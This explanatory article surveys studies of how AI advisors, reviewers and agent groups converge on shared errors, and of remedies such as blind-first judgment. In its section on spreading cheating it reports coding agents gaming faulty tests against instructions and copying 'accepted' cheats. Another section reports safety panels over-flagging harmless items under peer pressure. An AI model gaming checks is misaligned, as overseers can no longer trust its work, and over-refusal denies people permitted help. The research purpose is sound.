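Scientific peer review is useful for studying these problems because conferences record what human reviewers thought at each stage. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models then went through the later stages of a real review: the authors' rebuttal, a discussion among reviewers, and a decision by an area chair, the senior reviewer in charge of a paper.

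Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed best. But the panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Even when Wei and colleagues pooled all the models' comments, the panel missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

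If each model were as accurate as a human reviewer, and human reviewers' errors were unrelated, then by the effective-number formula eight models would be equivalent to 2.4 to 3.0 people if the models' errors had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.33. With that correlation, adding more models of the same kind could never make the panel equivalent to more than about three or four people.

In the results above, the models wrote their reviews separately. When they read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026). Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar result in teams of small models, where discussion produced agreement without any measurable gain in accuracy. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, and none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

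In another experiment, nine models played the area chair and decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. Newsroom America reports that in one case all nine accepted a paper the conference had rejected, but a majority rejected it after reading the human reviews instead.

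The comparison favours the human reviews because the people who made the real decisions had read them. A model that reads AI reviews has to predict those decisions from different evidence, so some of the gap between 5.8% and 11.2% would probably exist even if the AI reviews were just as good.

Both percentages are still far higher than they would be if the models' errors were independent. If each of the nine models independently disagreed with the conference on a quarter of the papers, all nine would disagree with it on about four papers in a million. A person who saw nine identical recommendations would have good reason to feel confident, but those recommendations would sometimes be closer to a single opinion.

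#### How good is the human yardstick?

Wei and colleagues measured agreement with human judgment, but a reviewer can agree with humans and still be wrong about a paper. Agreeing with human reviewers as well as another human does is also a low standard, because human reviewers often disagree. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), which covers 36,464 papers submitted to the 2027 ICLR conference, one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. In a smaller sample, the correlation with that average was 0.25 for a single human, and the median for twenty models was 0.35.

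Some of the models' shared departures from human opinion could be improvements. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than human reviews on every measure they could construct, even though the human reviewers were well-paid experts and editors and authors had judged their reviews unusually good. If that holds for conference papers, some of what Wei and colleagues counted as shared errors may be real flaws that all eight models noticed and the humans missed. The question is still open, because King and Worthington also cite two smaller comparisons on journal manuscripts that point in opposite directions.

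The finding about discussion is less vulnerable to the objection that human ratings are a poor measure of a paper's quality. If human ratings contain any information about quality, a discussion that made the models' ratings more accurate should also have brought them slightly closer to the human ratings. Noise in the human ratings could hide a small gain, but probably not a large one.

The human baseline may also be changing, because human reviewers now use the same models. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in content as well as wording, although it does not establish that AI use is the cause. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026 and found excessive agreement among the AI reviews, both on the same paper and across papers. It also found that having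 a model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. Adding a second AI reviewer may not fix this weakness.

Researchers can test a reviewer without relying on human opinion by inserting known faults into papers and counting how many it finds. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this with 12 AI systems, but a panel of models decided whether each review had found the fault. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions, all about one astrophysics paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five cases, the panel gave the reviewer credit and the researcher did not. Five disagreements in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so this is only a hint that AI graders are lenient towards AI reviewers. But such leniency would be hard to notice in a system where models do all the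 checking.

### One wrong verdict shown to a whole panel

The models in the peer-review study read complete reviews, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a verdict. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested verdicts given without reasons. Six open models judged whether items from six datasets were safe or unsafe. One harmless item asked for the best way to gut a fish. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading lines from six invented colleagues, such as "I think this answer is A". In a control condition, the six colleagues abstained.

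The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe. The table shows how often the average model and the panel flagged harmless items.

| What the models saw | Average model's false alarms | Panel's false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No colleagues | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six colleagues who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six colleagues who gave the wrong verdict | 87.5% | 100% |

In the first two rows, voting corrected many individual mistakes. In the third, it added to them, because several models flagged nearly every harmless item and outvoted the rest. Hu and Qu calculated that the panel would have reached 100% even if the models' remaining errors had been independent, because too many of the individual verdicts were already wrong before the vote.

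Mentioning colleagues without reporting any verdict from them, and then asking again, doubled the panel's false alarms. The wrong verdict therefore accounts for only part of the rise from 21.6% to 100%.

Models that disagreed with the other reviewers also switched to "unsafe" far more often (75% of cases) than to "safe" (17%). As a result, wrong verdicts only raised the share of harmful items the panel missed from 6.3% to 7.7%. Excessive caution is less dangerous than missed harm for a safety panel, but a reviewer that flags everything doesn't help the person in charge decide what to read.

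This caution did not protect every model from a claim of authority. When one supposed senior colleague called a harmful item safe, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned its correct verdict in 99% of cases, while Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B never did. OpenAI's models also varied in a small test of the original six-colleague message. Depending on the dataset, the message changed 78% to 95% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts on harmless items, but only 8% to 20% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 12% to 58% of the newer GPT-5.4 mini's. Anyone who builds a panel therefore has to test the particular models in it.

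### Popularity counts in large groups of agents

Hu and Qu wrote the verdicts they attributed to colleagues. In a working system, those verdicts come from other models, which may have followed earlier ones. These are the conditions for an information cascade. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 168,480 agents based on 13 models.

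The design follows Music Lab, a well-known experiment from 2006 in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Each agent had an invented age, sex, country and taste in music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate "worlds" for each model:

- In one world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations.
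- In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had already received.
- In another eight worlds of 720 agents, the songs were also listed in order of popularity.

The independent world serves as the blind estimate for a whole population. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the other worlds departed from it with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. A song with a share *q* of all recommendations in the independent world and a share *p* in another world contributes *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), and the divergence is the sum over all songs. It is zero when the shares are identical. With only two songs, a 50–50 split in the independent world and an 80–20 split in the other would give 0.19.

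Seeing the counts changed the choices of all 13 models. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as the people in Music Lab when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when they were ordered by popularity. Models without extended reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models with random order and 3.2 times as far with popularity order. GPT-5 came close to the human figure when songs were ordered by popularity, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far.

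The next table shows, for the ordered lists, how strongly each song's final popularity correlated with the independent choices, and how strongly later agents' choices correlated with those of the first 30 agents in the same world. The capability score comes from a composite of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis.

| Group | Capability score | Match with independent choices | Match with the first 30 |
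|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | – | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (reasoning) | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano (reasoning) | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

In the Gemma worlds, the first 30 agents settled the ranking and nearly 700 others repeated it. All these recommendations would look like overwhelming support for the top songs, but they contain hardly more information than the first 30 alone.

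By the correlation in the table, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed closer to their independent choices than people did, which seems to contradict the divergence figures. This is probably partly because people's independent choices were spread much more evenly over the songs, so even small shifts would lower the correlation. The comparison is also rough because people listened to songs by real bands and downloaded them, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures only as a qualitative benchmark.

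People and models also differed in whether good songs recovered from a poor start, and this difference is harder to attribute to the choice of measure. In 15 of the 16 human worlds where people saw the counts, later choices matched the independent ranking better than earlier ones had. The models showed no consistent recovery, and with ordered lists the average change was close to zero.

More capable models followed the consensus less. The rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85 with ordered lists and −0.55 with random ones, although the second could be due to chance (p = 0.051). Hashemi and colleagues can't separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning, because the reasoning models were also much more capable on average. Reasoning alone does not seem to be enough, since GPT-5 nano reasons before answering but has a low capability score and diverged further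 than some models that don't reason.

There is no correct song, so the experiment measures influence, not error. An agent that has seen only titles might sensibly use popularity to decide which lyrics to read. A reviewer that checks code for faults has better evidence and may be less easily swayed.

### Do larger models lock in more?

*Position: Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, May 2026) argues, by contrast, that larger models make an early mistake harder to correct, because they write more persuasive explanations and defer more readily to confident ones.

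Four agents with different roles, such as regulator and risk manager, considered each of 5,760 fictional credit applications in turn, and the last agent made the decision. The experiment covered all 24 possible orders with four open models, two small (3 and 7 billion parameters) and two large (70 and 72 billion). Agents based on small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time, and later agents corrected 20% of errors. With large models, agreement exceeded 99.9%, and later agents corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors.

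The order of the agents changed the large models' approval rate by at least 14 percentage points. If the agents almost always agreed and the outcome depended on who went first, some later agents must have given up a decision they would have made if they had gone first. High agreement alone doesn't show copying, but together with the effect of order, it is reasonable evidence that large models can lock in an early decision.

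The evidence that large models do so *more* than small ones is weaker. One passage gives the effect of order as a range of about 28 points for small models and 14 for large ones, and another gives 59 and 21. The two sets of figures conflict, and both contradict the paper's claim that the effect of order grows with model size.

The song experiment is better evidence on the effect of model size. It covers 13 models instead of four, includes newer ones, runs each version with visible counts in eight separate worlds, and compares each model with its own independent choices. The earlier conformity experiments that Hashemi and colleagues summarise are mostly consistent with it. In a 2025 study by Weng and colleagues, all eleven models conformed to false answers from peers, but larger ones did so less. In simulated online forums, small models also conformed more and reasoning models resisted more.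 However, in a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, larger models agreed more with the user's stated views.

Another difference between the two experiments could reconcile their results. The song agents saw only numbers, while the credit agents read one another's explanations. A more capable model may be better at discounting a count but more easily convinced by a fluent argument. Hashemi and colleagues warn that communication, incentives and harder tasks could increase susceptibility.

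### When a verdict spreads cheating

A verdict can also affect what agents do in their own work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

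Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code. An automatic check labeled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of the example, because the teams produced their own records and Vaid did not decide who saw what. In a later experiment he planted the records. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 44% of cases when the record contained no accepted cheat and in 96% when it contained one. An accepted cheat also raised GPT-4.1's rate, from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's, from 17% to 58%. Luna's rate without an accepted cheat was probably high because agents were told that code which passed the visible tests would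 be accepted. In a separate test, that statement alone raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so cheating is not inevitable.

The experiment most relevant to oversight replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it (34%) still cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, which they cannot learn from honest code. They may therefore have copied the method despite the verdict, whereas an "accepted" label seems to have worked as permission. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

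These agents were writing code, not reviewing it, and every task had a test that no honest solution could pass, which is less common in real projects. Still, the experiments show that accuracy alone isn't enough to judge how useful a reviewer is, because one wrong acceptance can lead to others and a correct rejection may not stop the fault from spreading.

### Reading the argument instead of the verdict

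Reviewers can still communicate usefully by sharing their arguments. A bare verdict gives the next reviewer nothing to examine, but an argument can point to a particular line of code or step in a calculation. Checking such a claim is often easier than discovering it, as it was for the models that Kawada and Kellis asked to check proposed answers.

Vaid provides some of the best evidence that reasons help. When an agent that had cheated merely endorsed its approach in the team's chat, cheating barely changed (53 of 84 agents, compared with 54 without the message). When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating, 18 of 84 cheated. In another experiment, with one cheater in the record, cheating fell from 61 of 80 agents to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two.

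The warning contained both an argument about the test and a reminder of the rule, so we can't tell which worked. It was also much less effective against an official verdict. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% cheated when the record labeled it "accepted".

Studies of *debate*, in which several models exchange answers and explanations over several rounds, give mixed results. Du and colleagues found in 2024 that debate made models' answers more factual, but Wynn and colleagues found in 2025 that it could lower accuracy because models abandoned correct answers. *The Cost Of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of a small model did better on difficult questions when they reconsidered their answers alone than when ten of them debated. Copies of one model mostly share the same knowledge and blind spots, so they can offer one another few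 arguments that each could not have produced alone.

Arguments seem to help most when the reader can verify them. According to Hashemi and colleagues, a 2026 study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo found that most methods for making a model resist wrong peers also made it less receptive to correct ones. Reasoning improved both resistance and receptiveness on questions whose answers a model could work out, but the trade-off remained on harder science questions and on questions of pure recall. A reader cannot derive whether a paper deserves a 6 or an 8, which may be why discussion did not improve the scores in the peer-review study, even though the models there read full reviews with reasons.

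If the first reviewer flags a fault and gives a verifiable argument for it, a second reviewer can check the argument and dismiss a false alarm. But the first reviewer gives no argument about faults it misses. In the example at the start, it missed 200 faults and said only that the work was sound. The second reviewer can find those faults only by examining the work itself, and the easiest way to ensure that it does is to have it finish its own review before reading the first one.

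## What keeps an advisor's judgment independent, and what does it cost?

A reviewer that finishes its own work before reading another's verdict can still use that verdict afterwards, and a forecaster can do the same with a consensus. The other remedies change the evidence, the model, the prompt or the mix of advisors, and many of them make a model less responsive to good advice as well as bad.

### Blind first, then reveal

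In the earnings example, the procedure has three steps.

1. The model reads only the filing and commits to an estimate of $2.40, which the user saves.
2. The model sees the analysts' average of $2.00.
3. The model reports both numbers, its final answer and the weight it gave the analysts. With the best weight from the earlier calculation, the final answer is $2.12 and the weight is 0.69.

With both numbers, the user can judge whether the disagreement is unusual. If the analysts typically miss by 20 cents and the model by 30, and their errors are unrelated, the typical gap between them is √(20² + 30²) = 36 cents. A gap of 40 cents is ordinary, but one of 90 cents would occur by chance for only about one company in 80. A gap that large is a reason to check whether the model has made an error, such as mistaking an annual figure for a quarterly one, or whether the analysts have missed something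 in the filing. If the model instead gave the analysts' forecast a weight of 0.875 and reported only the combined forecast, the same 90-cent gap would shrink to 11 cents, and the user would see no sign of a problem.

The user can also correct the weight. After a few dozen companies, they can use the saved blind estimates to measure how large the model's errors are and how strongly they correlate with the analysts' errors. If that correlation is 0.5 instead of zero, for example, the combined forecast should be $2.06 instead of $2.12.

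In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) tested this order on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model made three forecasts for each of 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. After each forecast, it received the human crowd's median and could revise. The table gives the models' Brier scores.

| Model | Blind forecast | Revised forecast | Plain average of blind forecast and crowd |
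|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Seeing the crowd's median improved both models' forecasts, but averaging that median with each model's blind forecast did slightly better than letting the model revise its own. That advantage is less certain than the reported p-values indicate, because the tests treated three forecasts of the same question as independent. Still, the models' revisions were no better than the simple average, and the user needs the blind forecast to calculate it.

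### Does a first answer make a model stubborn?

As mentioned earlier, models tend to keep a first answer they can see. This tendency is strong even when someone contradicts them. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B contradictory advice, it changed its answer in 85% of cases if its first answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible.

The lower rate was closer to what the advice justified. Given the stated accuracy of the advice, Gemma's confidence in the first answer fell an average of 30 percentage points too far when that answer was hidden and stayed 9 points too high when it was visible. Without any advice, seeing the answer left Gemma's confidence 21 points too high. This attachment to a visible answer partly cancelled out Gemma's overreaction to contradiction.

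Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, measured the benefit and the drawback of a visible first answer. Qwen3.5-27B answered multiple-choice questions that it got right only some of the time. It then read that another participant had chosen a different option, sometimes with an argument for it.

| What the model saw | Correct answers lost after a wrong claim | Wrong answers fixed after a correct claim |
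|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 27.6% | 80.2% |
| Claim, with its own first answer and reasoning visible | 1.9% | 23.3% |
| Claim and argument | 40.2% | 95.0% |
| Claim and argument, with its own first answer and reasoning visible | 20.5% | 71.4% |

When the model could see its first answer, bare claims swayed it less, whether they were wrong or right. Part of the drop in corrections would have happened without any claim, because the model also fixed fewer mistakes by itself when that answer was visible. After adjusting for this, Ni still found that bare claims corrected 40 points fewer mistakes when the model could see its answer. The drop for claims with arguments was not statistically reliable.

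An analysts' average is usually given as a number without reasoning. If the same holds for numerical forecasts, a model that can see its own $2.40 estimate and reasoning may give the analysts too little weight. Passing its work to a fresh conversation may not help, because the protection was about as strong when the prompt attributed the same text to someone else. It is safer to get only the blind estimate from the model and calculate the blend separately.

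That calculation needs enough past results. Alur and colleagues fitted weights for their system's forecast and the market price on their 76 ForecastBench market questions, testing the blend on questions left out of the fitting. The blend scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's forecast alone, which scored 0.075 and had already taken the price into account.

### Removing opinions from the evidence

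Hiding an analyst's rating leaves the arguments for it in the report, so Hu and Zhao also deleted every sentence containing a word marked as strongly subjective in the MPQA lexicon, a standard list of opinion words. The table gives the percentage of ratings that matched the shares' later performance.

| Model | Report with rating | Rating removed | Opinionated sentences also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
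| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.0% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 34.2% | 36.5% |

All three models improved, but each still scored below the 40% that always answering "neutral" would score. The improvement may not reflect better judgment. A model that couldn't predict returns would score 30% plus a tenth of the percentage of its answers that were "neutral", so Qwen3-8B could reach 36.5% by answering "neutral" 65% of the time. Removing praise and criticism from a report might well make a model more likely to give that answer.

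The filter also deletes information. In the paper's example, a report on the software company Oracle, it removed a plain list of Oracle's products and a sentence about what Oracle stood to gain from its deal with TikTok. Yet it kept a sentence about two "critical" products that would determine the company's future. Even a filter that recognised opinions perfectly would discard well-founded warnings along with empty enthusiasm, and it would not change which facts the analyst had chosen to include.

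### Retraining

Hu and Zhao then used direct preference optimization to train three small models to prefer independent answers. For each report, they created a pair of answers:

- The rejected answer came from a model that had read the analyst's opinions and followed the analyst's reasoning.
- The preferred answer came from a model that had read the report without those opinions. The researchers told this model how the share had later performed and asked for reasoning that led to that result.

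After training, Qwen3-8B scored 38.2%, Llama-3-8B 37.1% and Qwen2-7B 35.2%. With filtering alone, they had scored 36.5%, 34.9% and 33.8%.

The preferred answers rely on hindsight. If a healthy company's shares fell because of a lawsuit that nobody could have foreseen, the training rewards a model for finding reasons for pessimism in the report. The models also learn that 40% of the correct labels are neutral, whereas analysts rated only 27% of shares neutral. Answering neutral more often would raise their scores even if they had no skill in picking shares. Hu and Zhao don't describe holding back any reports for testing, so the models may already have learned some of the outcomes they were scored on. A better test would use older reports for training and later ones for scoring. It would also repeat the experiment with false ratings, because accuracy alone can't show that a model follows analysts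 less.

Training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at accepting evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason. On a fact-checking task, this made Llama-3.1-8B 33 percentage points less likely to give in, but also 54 points less likely to correct its mistakes after reading real evidence.

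This trade-off did not always occur. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the same kind of training made Llama-3.1-8B both firmer under pressure and better at using evidence. Ma and colleagues also trained the models on both goals together, which improved both in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task. Including examples in which the model should change its answer therefore helps but is not enough.

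### Prompting

Instructions are the easiest remedy to try, but they have done little to reduce the influence of irrelevant numbers. Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The supplied number's pull, which averaged about 16% of the answer scale, fell by 1.5% of the scale. It fell on all five questions and in five of seven models, but with so few questions the result could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Warning gpt-oss-120B about anchoring, as mentioned earlier, didn't help.

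A real consensus carries information, so an instruction to resist it can do harm. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested six methods for reducing conformity on 23 open models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. Each model answered questions alone, then saw four simulated peers agree on a different answer. The researchers measured how often models kept correct answers when the peers were wrong, and how often they accepted correct answers when the peers were right.

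On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the strongest published method, Reflection, saved 7.9 more of every 100 correct answers but lost 15.3 of every 100 possible corrections. It therefore raises accuracy only if the model is right and its peers wrong about twice as often as the reverse. When a model is shown a good market price, the price is likely to be right and the model wrong more often than the other way around. To avoid this trade-off, Hussain and Nielbo wrote their own instruction, which told models to change an answer only for a reason they could name. It saved 4.9 correct answers and lost 10.7 corrections per 100 of each.

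The exception is having a model reason before answering questions whose answers it can derive. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, this saved 7.2 more correct answers per 100 and gained 9.6 corrections, but it made no reliable difference in subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing a similar pattern across their datasets, but an independent rater who knew only the criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. An earnings forecast falls in between, because the model can calculate much from the filing but can't derive the result.

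Leading commercial models show a similar trade-off. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of claims from users and 27% of claims from reliable sources, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of the claims would have corrected a mistake, so Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the corrections from reliable sources. Prompts that warned models only about deferring to the user also made them less likely to accept claims from reliable sources.

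Where a claim appears also matters. On questions that Qwen3.5-27B almost never missed on its own, Ni found that a bare wrong claim caused errors in 21.7% of cases when it came just before the model answered, but 10.9% when it came in the system message, before the question. A false argument caused more errors before the question (67.2%) than after it (40.4%). Putting a bare consensus figure before the question may therefore reduce its influence, but it could do so just as much when the figure is accurate.

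Asking a model to assess the consensus may be better than ignoring it. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied prediction markets about which words company executives would use in earnings calls. Models gave better-calibrated forecasts when the prompt presented the market probability as a baseline to evaluate. Combining the models' forecasts with the market price improved predictions further.

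### Varied models and separate evidence

Adding a different model helps only if its errors differ enough from the first model's to make up for any lack of accuracy. Suppose one model typically misses by 30 cents and another by 45. The variance of their plain average is (30² + 45² + 2*r* × 30 × 45) / 4, where *r* is their error correlation. This is lower than the better model's variance only if *r* is below 0.25, and language models' errors are often more strongly correlated than that.

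Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median forecast of twelve varied models was less accurate than GPT-4 alone, with a Brier score of 0.20 compared with 0.15 (lower is better). Using varied models also doesn't replace a good consensus. The average of the 15 models that Douven tested had about twice the Brier score of the prediction market, even after he allowed for the market's continuous access to news.

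Adding a separate source of evidence can improve accuracy more than adding models. In the earnings example, suppose the blind estimate's variance of 9 consists of 5 from what the filing omits and 4 from how the model reads it. The average of ten models that read the same filing has a variance of 5 + 4/10 = 5.4. Now suppose two models read the filing and two others read equally informative data on the company's customers, with unrelated omissions. The average of these four has a variance of 5/2 + 4/4 = 3.5, so it is more accurate than the average of the ten that share one source.

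Results from Alur and colleagues also suggest that new evidence helps more than another opinion. On one set of ForecastBench questions, the average of ten independent runs had a Brier score of 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single run. A supervising model that only read the ten forecasts and reasoned about them scored 0.1168, worse than the average. A supervising model that also searched for facts to settle the disagreements scored 0.1125, better than the average. These differences are small.

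Assigning an agent to disagree is a poor substitute for evidence. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, one peer with the correct answer reduced the rate at which models adopted a wrong majority's answer from 22.8% to 15.3%. A devil's advocate that offered another wrong answer made no reliable difference.

Dividing the evidence also has a drawback. If one reviewer reads a company's accounts and another reads its contracts, neither can notice a conflict between them, so someone has to compare the two afterwards.

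### Rewarding disagreement

If a developer rewards an advisor for being different, it may exaggerate, as some analysts do. Suppose the evidence justifies a forecast *d* cents from the consensus, and the advisor reports one *x* cents from it. The advisor loses (*x* − *d*)² for inaccuracy and gains a bonus of λ*x*² for standing out, with λ between 0 and 1. Its score is highest at

*x* = *d* / (1 − λ).

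With λ = 0.5, it doubles its distance from the consensus. In the earnings example, it would report $2.25 when the evidence justified $2.12.

Rewarding an advisor for the margin by which it beats the consensus avoids this problem. The margin is the consensus's squared error minus the advisor's. Since the advisor can't change the consensus's error, it still does best by reporting its honest estimate. A prize for first place alone would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

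Low agreement is also a poor measure of independence, and selecting for it can favor a model that is easily misled. Of the models Hu and Zhao tested, DeepSeek-V2-Lite agreed least with the analysts when it saw their real ratings (78%), but it matched 56% of the false ratings, more than any model except Mistral-7B.

### Choosing a remedy

Someone who needs a single best answer should take the consensus into account. Withholding the market price made the AIA Forecaster less accurate, and telling an advisor to resist a good consensus would probably also reduce accuracy. The best approach is to get an estimate from an advisor that hasn't seen the consensus, then combine the two using weights based on past results. Without such results, a simple average is a reasonable start if the two sources seem about equally accurate.

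If an advisor's answer will be combined with others, only the estimate made without seeing the consensus should be included, and whoever combines the answers should add the consensus once. Estimize adopted a similar rule when it began hiding other forecasts from users until they had submitted their own. Money is usually better spent on separate sources than on more models that read the same source.

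A model that checks another system should record its own verdict before it sees that system's verdict, preferably after gathering some of the evidence itself. It can then read the other system's reasons and test them. Resisting a verdict given without reasons is a weakness in a forecaster with access to a good consensus, but it is useful in a reviewer whose task is to find what another missed. Working in this order adds a round of work and leaves a person with more disagreements to settle. That person should see the reviewer's original verdict as well as any revision, because a false argument led Qwen3.5-27B to abandon a fifth of its correct answers even when it could see its own reasoning.
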